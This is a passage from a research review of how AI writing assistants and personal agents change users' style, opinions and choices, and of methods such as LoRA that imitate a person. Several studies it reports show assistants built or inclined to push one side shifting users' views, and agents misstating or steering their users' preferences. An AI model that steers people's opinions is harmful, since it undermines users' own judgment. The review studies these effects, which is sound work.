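Real users can reject or correct a rewrite, so Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 100 people wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They randomly assigned 45 to write without AI and let the other 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Of these 55, 28 had the model generate less than 40% of their text, if any, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among the heavy users than in the group without AI. Heavy users also found their essays less creative and much less in their own voice than the group without AI did, but they were just as satisfied with them.

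Participants were assigned to the two groups at random, but those with AI chose how much to use it. Someone with no firm view about money may well be more willing to let a model write the essay, and would have written a neutral one anyway. Random assignment makes it possible to check for this, because the two groups should have started with the same mix of opinions. If the heavy users were simply people without strong views, the light users would have to be less neutral than the group without AI. Comparing all 55 people with AI to all 45 without it would also remove the bias, but it would dilute the effect. If the model influenced only the 27 heavy users, the 68.9% would shrink to about 34%, which would be hard to detect with 100 people.

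A much larger experiment avoids the problem by getting both kinds of text from the same people. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults each write a paragraph on three political propositions. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote another version from the person's numerical rating, bullet points or full paragraph. The writers could edit this version until it reflected their opinion, but they made changes only 23% of the time. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own paragraph, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

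Another 10,017 people rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI was involved. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted versions made the same writers seem more extreme (by 4.5 points), more confident (7.8) and more informative (23.4), but less angry (3.7). They also made the writers seem more alike. The standard deviation of perceived confidence fell from 24.1 to 20.5, because writers who sounded unsure on their own gained far more than those who already sounded confident.

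AI made essays more neutral in one experiment and opinions more extreme in the other, probably because the models received different information about the writers' views. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, the model always received the writer's position in some form and stated it more forcefully. In the other experiment, people writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, and the model apparently weighed up both sides by default. An agent might therefore make its user sound undecided when her brief is vague and dogmatic when it is clear.

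AI assistance can affect how readers treat a writer. In a follow-up game with real money, 802 readers could give up to 20p to a paragraph's writer, in the hope of getting some back. They gave 1.56p more when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The difference was 2.49p where AI had most changed how the writer came across, and 0.58p where it had changed this least.

### Editing the model's draft

Few people in that study edited at all. Baumler and colleagues tested what editing can achieve when people try, using texts in which personal style matters, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. Their 81 participants wrote some texts on their own. For the other texts, participants listed the details to include, o4-mini wrote a draft of about 150 words, and participants spent at least two minutes editing it to sound like themselves.

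Editing brought the drafts 0.55 standard deviations closer to the participants' unassisted writing, as measured by LUAR, the authorship embedding from the previous section. It also moved each draft more towards its own editor's style than towards other participants', so people were adding some of their own style and not just making the text sound generally human. But the edited texts remained much closer to the model's style than to their editors' (a gap of 1.43 standard deviations). They also resembled other people's edited texts more than their own editors' unassisted writing.

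That gap is probably somewhat exaggerated. LUAR's scores partly reflect whether a text is machine-written, regardless of whose style it resembles. The samples of each person's own style also came from different tasks, so LUAR might compare someone's edited vows with an apology she wrote alone. The similarity between vows and an apology that she wrote alone would be a fairer upper limit for the score.

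The participants noticed no gap, rating the edited texts as just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone (a difference of 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.19). Their ratings of individual texts correlated only weakly with LUAR's scores, at 0.24. After the experiment, 58 of the 81 said they would rather edit an AI draft in future than write such texts alone.

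Participants' edits suggest why their sense of what sounded like them differed from the measurements. They took out em dashes and words like "dive", which have a reputation as signs of AI, and changed "assistance" to "help". The largest changes in van Nuenen's study were in function words and vocabulary diversity, which are hard to see in a single text. Baumler and colleagues suggest that participants may have overlooked such features or may not regard them as part of their style. If they don't, there is no mistake to correct, because people are entitled to decide what sounds like them. The experiment had no recipients, so it couldn't test whether a bride or an offended friend would agree.

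The heavy users in the money essays did notice that their voice was gone. Their task and model differed from the editors', among other things, but perhaps the main difference is that nobody had asked them to make the text their own. If so, a feeling of authenticity may depend partly on how much work a person puts in, and would be a poor guide to how close the text is to their usual style. The feeling would still matter to users of agents, who often approve a message without working on it.

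### Why do the changes run in one direction?

Three companies separately trained the models in van Nuenen's study, yet all three models shifted the stories in the same direction. Van Nuenen says the experiment cannot identify the cause, but other work offers some evidence about it.

One possible cause is training on human preferences, in which developers adjust a model towards answers that raters like. If most raters like polished, informative and confident text, the model learns to write that way for everyone. The best support comes from an attempt by Röttger and colleagues to undo one of the distortions, the increase in extremity. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance did not significantly reduce the increase (6.2 points, against 7.4 without the instruction). They then trained a program on the readers' ratings and had it choose, from several drafts, the one closest to the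 writer's own stance. This reduced the increase to 3.4 points, but writers preferred the AI version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The chosen drafts also sounded less clear and less confident, and writers had liked those qualities. A developer that optimises for approval would therefore tend to bring the distortion back. Warning the writers in advance didn't help either, as they edited no more and preferred the AI version about as often.

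Raters may also prefer familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that attributes the loss of variety in models' writing partly to this "typicality bias" in preference data. It also cites evidence that much of the loss happens in supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model to copy example answers. Abdulhai and colleagues propose that preference training favours whatever convinces most people, which would explain why their models used both more emotional and more analytical language. This is plausible, but they did not compare models before and after such training.

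*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that base models, which have had neither kind of training, often matched human style better than instruction-tuned models, at least in English. In *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), base models generally adapted more than tuned models to the style of the preceding text. The main exception was proper nouns, which the tuned models repeated too often. According to research reviewed in *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026), this later training mostly changes stylistic words.

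The main counter-evidence is *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), which compared 13 base and tuned models with human text on 24 features. On average, 19.9 of the features differed from the human rate by more than 10%, and tuning did not reduce that number. So some of the divergence must already arise in the initial training or in how models pick words. Human writers often choose words to which a language model assigns a low probability, so a program that favours likely words will sound more uniform even if raters never preferred uniform text. But the count can't show that later training is harmless, because it treats a slight deviation beyond the 10% margin the same as a tenfold one. Models also deviate in different ways. These 13 used em dashes at about a fifth of the human rate, while van Nuenen's three used far more dashes than the people whose stories they were rewriting.

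The request also contributes. A model told to rewrite a text must change something, even when the prompt leaves out the word "improve", as van Nuenen's did. Asking only for grammar corrections removes that pressure, and in the student essays it reduced the shift by a factor of five to nine. The later stages of training look like the best-supported cause of the narrowing in commercial models, but of these causes, a user controls only the scope of the request.

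### Do writers come to share the assistant's opinions?

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether a writing assistant can change the writer's views as well as the text. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them an autocomplete assistant set up to argue one side. Waldron (2023) reported in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with a biased assistant were twice as likely as people without one to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to express that opinion in a survey afterwards.

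A larger follow-up, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, covered topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons. In two experiments with 2,582 people in total, attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The shift was almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, and about three-quarters of those who had AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference.

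Reading one-sided arguments may explain part of this, but not all of it, because the same suggestions had less influence when people read them as static text. Writing with the suggestions seems to add to the effect. Even people who accepted none of them ended up closer to the assistant's position than people who had no assistant. Like the heavy users above, they are a self-selected group, but here the selection probably makes the effect look smaller, since people who reject every suggestion are likely to be those who disagree with the assistant.

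In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) studied how this happens by interviewing 19 people straight after a writing session while replaying it to them. Suggestions appeared after a pause of a second or two, often before the writer had finished a thought, and the writer's task changed from thinking of something to say to deciding whether to agree with the suggestion. Writers agreed easily. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could always have changed the text.

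Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment, including 462 without AI. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, such as mental health, the more they wrote about it, even in the parts they typed themselves. This correlation is weaker evidence that the suggestions influenced them than the interviews make it seem, because the assistant based its suggestions on what the person had already written. Someone who began with mental health would therefore also have seen more suggestions about it.

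The researchers built in the bias in all these experiments. Mor Naaman, who worked on them, called bias explicitly built into AI interactions "a very plausible scenario" in a statement quoted by Scientific American. Ordinary models can also favour one side, as the gun-control texts show. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) examined advice on public policy and found a clear pull towards the model's own position in Grok 4.6 and a much weaker one, or none, in five other models. It is unclear how much an unintended bias would change a writer's opinions. An agent that drafts a whole email might change them less than autocomplete does, because the user skips the writing, which seems to add to the effect. But a user who skips the writing would also be less likely to notice that the email misstates her view.

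Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. None of these experiments tested whether writing first protects a person's opinions, but it does seem to reduce distortion in the text. In the study by Röttger and colleagues, the average distortion was 10.5 points when the model had only a numerical rating and 10.2 when it had bullet points. It was 6.0 when the model was asked to improve the writer's full paragraph and 4.8 when it was asked to rewrite it.

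## Can examples or training on a person's writing restore the voice?

Asking a model to keep the writer's voice undid only about a third of the changes in van Nuenen's rewrites, and when people edited a model's drafts, the results were still closer to the model's style than to their own. In both cases the model had at most a page of the person's writing. A personal agent may have years of sent email to draw on.

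### What each method changes

Samples, style profiles and retrieved messages change the text that the model reads, while fine-tuning changes its weights.

The simplest method is to put samples of the person's writing in the prompt, as in Sawant's experiment with bloggers. A written style profile replaces the samples with a model's description of the person's tone, formality, vocabulary and sentences. The user can read and correct the profile, but it omits any traits the model did not detect.

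Retrieval picks samples to suit the task. Nicolicioiu, Iofinova and colleagues (2024) built *Panza*, an email assistant that compares each request with the user's sent mail and puts the most similar messages in the prompt. For a reply to the late supplier, the prompt would then include her earlier replies to late suppliers.

The weights that fine-tuning changes are arranged in large tables of numbers called matrices, and retraining all of them for every user would be expensive. Most personal systems therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each original matrix W alone and adds a small correction, called an adapter:

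W' = W + (α/r)BA

Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. A has r rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and r columns. If the rank r is 8, A and B together have 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as W. Training adjusts only these, while α is a fixed number that scales the correction. With r = 1, A would be a single row that measures how far the input points in one direction, and B would be a single column that the adapter adds in proportion to that measurement. For example, the row might respond when a sentence is about to give a reason, and the column might then make "because" more likely, though real directions are rarely so easy to name. With r = 8, the adapter can make eight such corrections per matrix.

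Training also needs pairs of inputs and the outputs the model should produce. Few people have machine-written versions of their own paragraphs, so developers start with the user's writing and have a model rewrite it. The model polishes the user's sentence about her dad's boiler into "Sleep was scarce that week", and the adapter learns to turn the polished version back into hers. In *Small Is Enough*, Chakravorty (2026) had three small models from different companies paraphrase every paragraph, so that the adapter would not learn to undo only one model's habits. A program then made half of the paraphrases worse by adding stock phrases and replacing words like "use" with "utilize". Training counted errors only on the user's own words, because otherwise the adapter would also have learned to write the machine version.

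To teach an adapter to write from scratch, the training input is an instruction instead of a paraphrase. In Panza, a model summarizes each old email as an instruction, such as "Write an email to Joanne to set up a meeting on Wednesday", and the adapter learns to produce the original email from that instruction.

### How far do examples in the prompt go?

*Catch Me If You Can?* tested prompting on 400 everyday writers of news articles, emails, blogs and forum posts. For each real text, a model wrote a new version from a summary of the content and five random samples by the same author. Classifiers trained on the authors' real writing then ranked the candidate authors, of whom there were 50 to 150 for each kind of text. The table shows how often the right author ranked in the top five when Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the text. Without examples, the model's texts were matched to the right author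 less often than the author's own texts were. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of that gap that the examples closed.

| Kind of writing | No examples | Five examples | Author's own texts | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 87.7% | 92.2% | 94.9% | 62% |
| Emails | 28.9% | 59.6% | 79.8% | 60% |
| Blogs | 19.6% | 44.3% | 95.5% | 33% |
| Forum posts | 19.1% | 35.6% | 89.7% | 23% |

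Imitation worked better in news and email than in the two informal genres, blogs and forum posts, where most of what identifies an author was still missing. The high scores for news mostly reflect subject matter, because journalists cover different topics and the classifiers could recognise them even when the model had no examples. The improvement in emails is more impressive, although some of it may come from names and sign-offs copied from the samples.

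Increasing the number of samples from two to ten changed the results little. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text, much as retrieval does, lowered attribution from 69% to 36% for emails and from 44% to 22% for blogs, averaged over three models on a subset of the texts. The researchers suspect that samples on one topic show too little of the author's range. But a separate measure based on explicit features of style barely changed (from 72% to 70% for emails), so it seems at least as likely that random samples did better because they bring in the author's other favourite subjects, which the classifiers also use.

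Retrieval is still useful for content. Nicolicioiu and colleagues found that models with retrieval but no fine-tuning wrote coherent emails with the right personal details, but largely failed to match the user's style. For the late supplier, the agent could find what she agreed to last time in her old replies, which may matter more than her phrasing.

The models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (Gupta and Ishihara, 2026) tested six models available in January 2026 on 100 ordinary Amazon reviewers. Each model read three reviews of about 700 words and wrote one in the same style about a different kind of product. Measured with LUAR, two reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. Claude Opus 4.5's imitations were 0.38 from their targets and GPT-5.2's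 were 0.45, so neither came closer than a stranger's review would. Five of the six models passed as the reviewer in 0% to 2.5% of attempts when judged by the cut-off that best separates same-author from different-author pairs.

The sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, passed in 32.5%, largely by copying. Under each of two prompts, including one that forbade copying, its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples. Real reviewers also repeat themselves, and a comparison of each person's own reviews found 58 identical sentences. Most of the other models reused phrases less than the reviewers did, so they missed part of how people write. An agent that never repeated its user's stock phrases would also sound wrong, so a sensible target is the user's own rate of repetition.

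Detailed guidance on style helped little. It brought four of the models closer to their targets by less than 0.02, barely changed GPT-5.2 and made Grok 4.1 Fast clearly worse. The results probably overstate how well the models imitate people, since Gupta and Ishihara chose the 100 most consistent of 2,144 reviewers, and consistent writers were easier to imitate. But LUAR scores are affected by machine-written text in general, so some of the failures may have little to do with the individual. Models released later in 2026 may also do better, but nobody appears to have tested them on ordinary people's writing.

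### Fine-tuning on a novelist's complete works

The best evidence for fine-tuning comes from *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, which compared human and AI imitations of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Writers from leading American graduate programmes imitated each author in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers, with 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style prepared with literature PhD students, and details of what the passage should contain. For each of 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the author's complete works. Then 28 expert readers and 516 general readers compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and picked the one closer in style to an original passage.

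The study reports odds ratios, which divide the odds that readers pick the AI excerpt by the odds that they pick the human one. If readers pick the AI excerpt with probability p, those odds are p/(1 − p) and (1 − p)/p, so the ratio is (p/(1 − p))². A ratio of 1 means an even split, and 8.16 means that readers picked the AI excerpt about 74% of the time, which is roughly three times as often as the human excerpt, rather than eight times.

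| Readers | AI method | Odds ratio for style | AI excerpt chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | Prompting | 0.16 | 29% |
| Experts | Fine-tuning | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers | Prompting | 1.06 | 51% |
| General readers | Fine-tuning | 16.65 | 80% |

Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned excerpts shared little wording with the originals, so copying does not explain the result.

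But the experiment compared the AI only with human imitators, not with new work by the novelists themselves. The human writers had 20 excerpts to learn from, while the fine-tuned models had every book. The prompts also named the author, and GPT-4o's original training data probably included these famous writers' work, or at least reviews of it. It would contain nothing about a typical office worker. Finally, 450 words is long for an email but short for fiction, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether a voice would hold up over a chapter.

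The amount an author had written made no visible difference to the results. But Paramveer Dhillon, one of the researchers, suggests in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* that the model struggled with Tony Tulathimutte partly because he has written fewer books. He also suggests that Tulathimutte's transgressive humour and internet slang are hard to reproduce without sanitising them. The second explanation fits the overall results better, though one author is too few to settle the question.

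### Sounding human and sounding like this person

Text can stop sounding like a machine without sounding like the person it is meant to imitate. Chakravorty showed this in an experiment published in July 2026, which used 414 training paragraphs and 73 test paragraphs from about 36 scientific papers by one researcher. Four small Qwen2.5 models with rank-8 adapters rewrote AI paraphrases of the test paragraphs.

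The adapters' rewriting removed about half of the stock words and phrases that Chakravorty lists as signs of machine writing. Five AI judges rated how machine-written the texts seemed, from 0 to 10. The researcher's own paragraphs averaged 3.5, the paraphrases 6.9 and the rewrites 5.3, so the adapters closed a little under half the gap. However, an authorship classifier gave the rewrites a probability of only 0.51 to 0.53 of being the researcher's, close to even odds. Chakravorty concludes that the adapters mainly made the text more natural and did little to recover a personal style.

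The classifier is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the conclusion may well be right. It was trained to tell the researcher's paragraphs from AI paraphrases of them, with no other human writing for comparison, so even a score of 0.9 could have meant only that the text didn't read like AI writing. The results also lack scores for the paraphrases and the original paragraphs, which would serve as floor and ceiling, so it is unclear how far 0.52 is from the starting text's score. Many of the papers also had co-authors, which makes it less clear whose style the adapters were supposed to learn.

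*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) compared adapters trained separately for different users. It found 32 directions, 0.8% of those available, that captured 54% to 68% of the changes in other users' adapters (measured by squared size). Random directions captured under 1%. Much of what a personal adapter learns therefore lies in directions it shares with other users' adapters, as one would expect if it mostly learned to write like a person doing that task. The overlap doesn't prove this, because two users' adapters can move in the same direction by different amounts, or in opposite ways. Indeed, the paper's own system stores only eight trained numbers per user and still outperformed private adapters with 4.19 million, although the tests measured correct labels, ratings and word overlap rather than voice.

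A fairer test of personal style measures whether a text has moved towards one particular author. Thillainathan, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorMix*, trained adapters on ten authors with plenty of text, then blended up to ten of these adapters to imitate a new author from 16 short samples. The blend can give an adapter negative weight, which pushes the text away from that author's habits. Without this option, the method failed almost completely. On a style measure not used in training, the best blend scored 0.35 for movement towards the target. GPT-5.1, prompted with the same 16 samples, scored 0.23, barely more than the 0.21 for text that a model had rewritten in a neutral style.

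Human raters also rated the blend as better. They judged its style correctly in 63% of cases, compared with 40% for GPT-5.1 and 50% expected from guessing. However, the raters hardly agreed with one another, and their ratings did not correlate with the main automatic measure of style. The method was tested only on literary works from Project Gutenberg, not on emails.

### Would it work with a few hundred emails?

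The novelists' results may not hold for someone with 300 sent emails. Fine-tuning and generation cost $25 to $276 per author, which at the quoted prices implies training on roughly 0.9 to 11 million tokens (words or parts of words), counting any repeated passes over the books. Three hundred emails of 60 words come to about 25,000 tokens. The smallest set of books was probably more than ten times larger, even if the training went through each book several times. The lack of a link with corpus size among the novelists is therefore little evidence about such a small amount of text.

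The most encouraging evidence comes from Panza, for which Nicolicioiu and colleagues fine-tuned small models on the email of nine people, each of whom supplied 150 to 742 messages. They concluded that fewer than 100 messages are enough for a convincing imitation. Fine-tuned models consistently outperformed prompted ones, and readers could attribute the output to the right person. But the emails also contained facts about the sender, so readers may have relied on those instead of the style. The main automatic measures were based on shared wording and general resemblance to the user's real email, so they couldn't isolate style either.

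Other work with small models also favours fine-tuning. Zhang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Weightless Fine-Tuning*, had Qwen3-8B write titles for researchers' papers. Word overlap with the real titles was 0.461 after fine-tuning on each researcher's earlier titles and 0.372 with five examples in the prompt. Some of that advantage could come from technical vocabulary. A large amount of training text is evidently not enough by itself, since Chakravorty's adapters learned from around 120,000 words, far more than 300 emails from most people would contain, and showed little sign of a personal style. The small models and the conventions of scientific prose may both have contributed to that result.

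Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at keeping to the content it is asked to convey. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, asked models to write passages with specified content in the style of authors from Project Gutenberg. GPT-4, working from a prompt, scored 99.9 out of 100 for content and 10.8 for style. An 8-billion-parameter model with ordinary fine-tuning scored 59.6 for content and 44.3 for style, and it reused much more of the training text. To reduce the problem, the researchers first trained an adapter on plain restatements of the books to find the directions that carry content. They then blocked those directions while training a second adapter on style, which raised the scores to 68.2 for content and 55.1 for style. Four of the six classifiers used to score style came from the researchers'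 own method, but the other two ranked the systems in the same order.

A novelist might tolerate a content score of 68, but in an email to a supplier, the correct delivery date matters more than the sender's voice. It looks safer to have a strong general model write the first draft and a small personal adapter rewrite it in the user's style. Chakravorty's and Thillainathan's systems could both do the rewriting. The rewrite can still change the meaning, so the agent would have to check dates, amounts and promises against the first draft before sending anything.

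## When an agent decides for someone, does it decide as they would?

An agent replying to the late supplier has to decide whether to accept the delay, however well it imitates the user's voice. To test whether an agent would make the same choices as a particular person, researchers give a model information about that person, ask both the same questions and compare the answers. Many call such a model a digital twin.

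### How a model stands in for one person

Most of these experiments prompt a model with text about the person. The shortest is a demographic profile, which lists facts such as age, region and political party. Richer texts contain the person's answers to earlier surveys, a record of their past choices or an interview transcript. Personal agents usually rely on stored preferences, which are a less complete mix of the same kinds of evidence.

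*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early test. An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and views on society. GPT-4o then answered survey questions as each person, with that person's whole transcript in its prompt. The main test used 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances.

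People do not always answer such questions the same way twice, so the participants took the survey again two weeks later. They repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. It would be unfair to expect more of a simulation, so Park and colleagues divided one figure by the other:

normalised accuracy = (simulation's agreement with the person) / (person's agreement with themselves)

The simulations matched 68.85% of the answers, for a score of 0.85 (0.69 / 0.81). Simulations given only a demographic profile scored 0.71, and those given a paragraph the person had written about themselves scored 0.70.

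### Why accuracy can mislead

Suppose that 80 of 100 people choose option A and 20 choose B. An agent that always answers A is right for 80% of them without using any information about them as individuals. If people repeat their own choice 90% of the time, the agent's normalised accuracy is 0.89 (0.80 divided by 0.90), which is higher than the 0.85 above.

A second agent answers B for 14 of the 20 people who chose B, but also for 14 of the 80 who chose A. It is also right for 80 people. The two agents differ in their correlation across individuals, which measures whether an agent answers B more often for people who chose B than for people who chose A. The second agent's correlation is 0.47. The first agent's is undefined because its answers never vary, but researchers usually count it as 0. The slope b, the earlier yardstick, is 14/20 − 14/80, or 0.53, for the second agent and 0 for the first.

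Correlation, however, ignores errors that are the same for every user. The shifting agents in the earlier table declined two requests too many for every user, but they would still have a perfect correlation.

Across many questions, a twin's answers can correlate well with a person's even if the model knows nothing about that person, because nearly everyone agrees with some statements and hardly anyone agrees with others. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore measures correlations both across questions and across people, as well as how the twin's error changes with the person's answer. In terms of the earlier measure, the slope of that relation is b − 1, so a slope of −0.8 would mean that b is only 0.2.

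### Tests on thousands of answers

*Twin-2K-500* (2025) is a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Digital twins built from it reached 87% of the retest benchmark, similar to the interview-based simulations. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people to 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a particular article or apply for a particular job. GPT-4.1 answered for each participant after reading that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text.

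Accuracy in the table is 1 minus the average error, with the error expressed as a share of the response scale.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The 500 answers barely improved the twins' accuracy. Twins given them were not significantly more accurate than twins given 14 demographic facts, and only 0.014 more accurate than twins given no information. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 it was still weak. The slope b equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the spread of the twins' answers to the spread of the people's. The twins' answers varied less than the people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so a typical b must have been below 0.2, which is severe compression.

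Inconsistency in people's own answers explains only a little of the twins' low correlation with them. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), which also tested twins from this dataset, points out that this inconsistency limits how accurate any twin can be. But even if people's answers on two occasions had a correlation of only 0.6, a twin that predicted their stable views perfectly would reach √0.6, or about 0.77. Newer models didn't help much either. Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, among others, and the highest correlation in any version was 0.232.

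A 2026 revision of the interview study gives more encouraging results. Park and colleagues repeated the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5 and, in one condition, combined the interviews with survey answers, leaving out the question being predicted. In a comparison covering 200 of the participants, simulations given only a demographic profile agreed with the real person 61% of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 75% of the time, so they were closer to the model's default than to the person. When simulations were given the interview and survey answers, agreement with the person rose to 73% and agreement with the default fell to 64%. Participants' own answers were consistent 80% of the time, so normalised accuracy (73% divided by 80%) was about 0.91. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which develops such simulations, but the data were collected before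 the company was founded.

The same study's simulations clearly failed to predict choices in five economic games. Participants had played these for real money, deciding for example how much to share with a stranger. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1. Simulations with a demographic profile had an error of 0.27, and those with interviews and surveys 0.29. The extra information also lowered the correlation across people, from about 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.50. A smaller model fine-tuned on the participants' answers had the lowest error, 0.24, but it gave nearly everyone the same answer.

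One likely reason rich information helped so much with the survey and so little with the games and the 19 new studies is that it was more closely related to the survey questions. The researchers estimated that the interviews stated the answer to about one survey question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. Answers about attitudes are also good evidence of other attitudes. An interview about someone's childhood and politics contains much less about how they would split $10, and people may describe themselves as more generous than they are. The model's default then fills the gap, as it does when instructions are incomplete. In both studies, simulations made choices closer to those of a perfectly rational player than people did, and in the study by Peng and colleagues they also showed knowledge that their human counterparts lacked.

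If this explanation is right, an agent that has seen a user turn down forty suppliers could predict her next refusal of a supplier fairly well, but it would have little basis for predicting how she treats an employee who asks for leave.

### Choosing for real users

An agent's choices can cost its user money, unlike answers to a survey. In *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026), 267 American adults chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an agent that would make similar choices for them. Both their own later choices and the agents' could determine a bonus payment. One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, saw only the past choices, and another saw only the instructions.

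The agent given the person's past choices matched 74% of their new choices, and the one given instructions matched 71%. An agent that knew nothing about the person matched 65%, so the 13 past choices added nine percentage points. A standard economic model fitted to the same choices matched 75%. The study did not retest participants, so it is hard to say how much better any agent could have done.

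Two well-chosen past decisions were as informative as the written instructions. When Claude wrote the instructions from a person's past choices, the match rate rose to 73%, which suggests that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. People whose choices departed most from standard economic theory lost the most by writing instructions, perhaps because their preferences take more explaining. When participants were asked which of the two agents should act for them, 56% of those for whom it made a difference picked the better one, which is not significantly better than chance.

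Matz and colleagues followed their Facebook study with an experiment on films, books and podcasts. The 348 participants picked 10 to 15 of each from catalogues of 150 items. GPT-5-mini then picked the same number for them, either with no information about the person or with a 20-line summary of their ChatGPT history. Without the summary, the agent chose items 2.2 standard deviations more popular than people's own choices, but with it, the agent's choices were 0.74 standard deviations more distinctive than the person's own.

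The agent mostly added a similar amount of obscurity for everyone (a high c with b near 0) rather than amplifying individual tastes. People with unusual tastes were generally no more likely to get unusual selections than people with ordinary tastes. But the selections reflected differences between people much better when the agent saw what the person had chosen in the same category, especially if it picked all the items at once. This again suggests that evidence from the same kind of decision is the most useful.

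These two experiments compared choices, but asking users whether they are happy gives a rosier picture. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees for less than ten minutes each, then bought and sold their belongings for a week without checking back. The agents made 186 deals. Participants rated the deals as fair and were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. However, they were volunteers who work for the company that makes the model, and the study did not record what they would have bought themselves. People whose agents ran on a weaker model got worse prices and did not seem to notice. One man's agent chose a snowboard that suited his taste, but he already owned the same one and would not have bought it himself.

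Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, examined the gap between satisfaction and agreement. Twelve people in the UK helped design GPT-5 agents to represent them in decisions about household energy. Each person corrected a description of themselves, compared the agent's answers to three scenarios with their own, and refined the description where the answers differed. Ten of the twelve strongly agreed that the agent represented their preferences well.

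Participants and agents then answered new scenarios separately, and their agreement ranged from nearly complete to almost none. Some people chose "neither" when asked whether they supported a proposal, but no agent did. Agents also chose "strongly" more often than people. On one numerical question, people's answers varied widely, while the agents' clustered around the middle of the scale. When asked whether to slow down electric-car charging at times of low renewable generation, some agents and their users took opposite sides, and it was always the agent in favour and the user against. Those users were thinking about needing the car in a hurry.

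No participant could have seen these patterns, because each saw only one agent. Fell also describes people shifting towards their agent's position. One man wanted a discount tariff to depend on the time of day, and his agent raised the difficulty this would cause some households. He decided it had "very, very cleverly captured everything that I would want". He may well have been right, since few people have settled views on energy tariffs, and their answers to the later survey may have been unstable too. The study had only twelve participants, so its numbers can't be generalised. But if users adopt what their agents propose, their approval is weak evidence that the agents would choose as the users would have on their own.

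When an agent shops for someone, how a shop presents its goods can also cause errors. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) ran consumer-choice experiments on agents and concludes that superficial cues easily sway their choices. An agent's choice can therefore depend on the seller's page layout and the model's default as well as the user's preferences.

### Turning a description into a caricature

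An agent that knows one striking thing about its user may apply it everywhere. Someone who describes herself as frugal might still take a taxi when it rains and buy good shoes. An agent told only that she is frugal would have no reason to choose either for her, yet its choices would look faithful to anyone who had read her description.

Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2025), in *When Artificial Minds Negotiate*, measured this with a game in which one player offers to split €40 equally or keep 80%, and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Seventeen open models played as characters with five levels of selfishness, written to match a psychological scale. The share of equal offers fell from 91% at the least selfish level to 17% at the most selfish. Among 4,166 people who had taken the psychological test, more selfish players also made fewer fair offers, but the models' decline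 was 34% steeper.

This is amplification of the trait, but the 34% figure depends on how one matches the five descriptions to people's test scores. The most selfish character's prompt included "You ruthlessly pursue your own interests", and a person can score high on a questionnaire without being that extreme.

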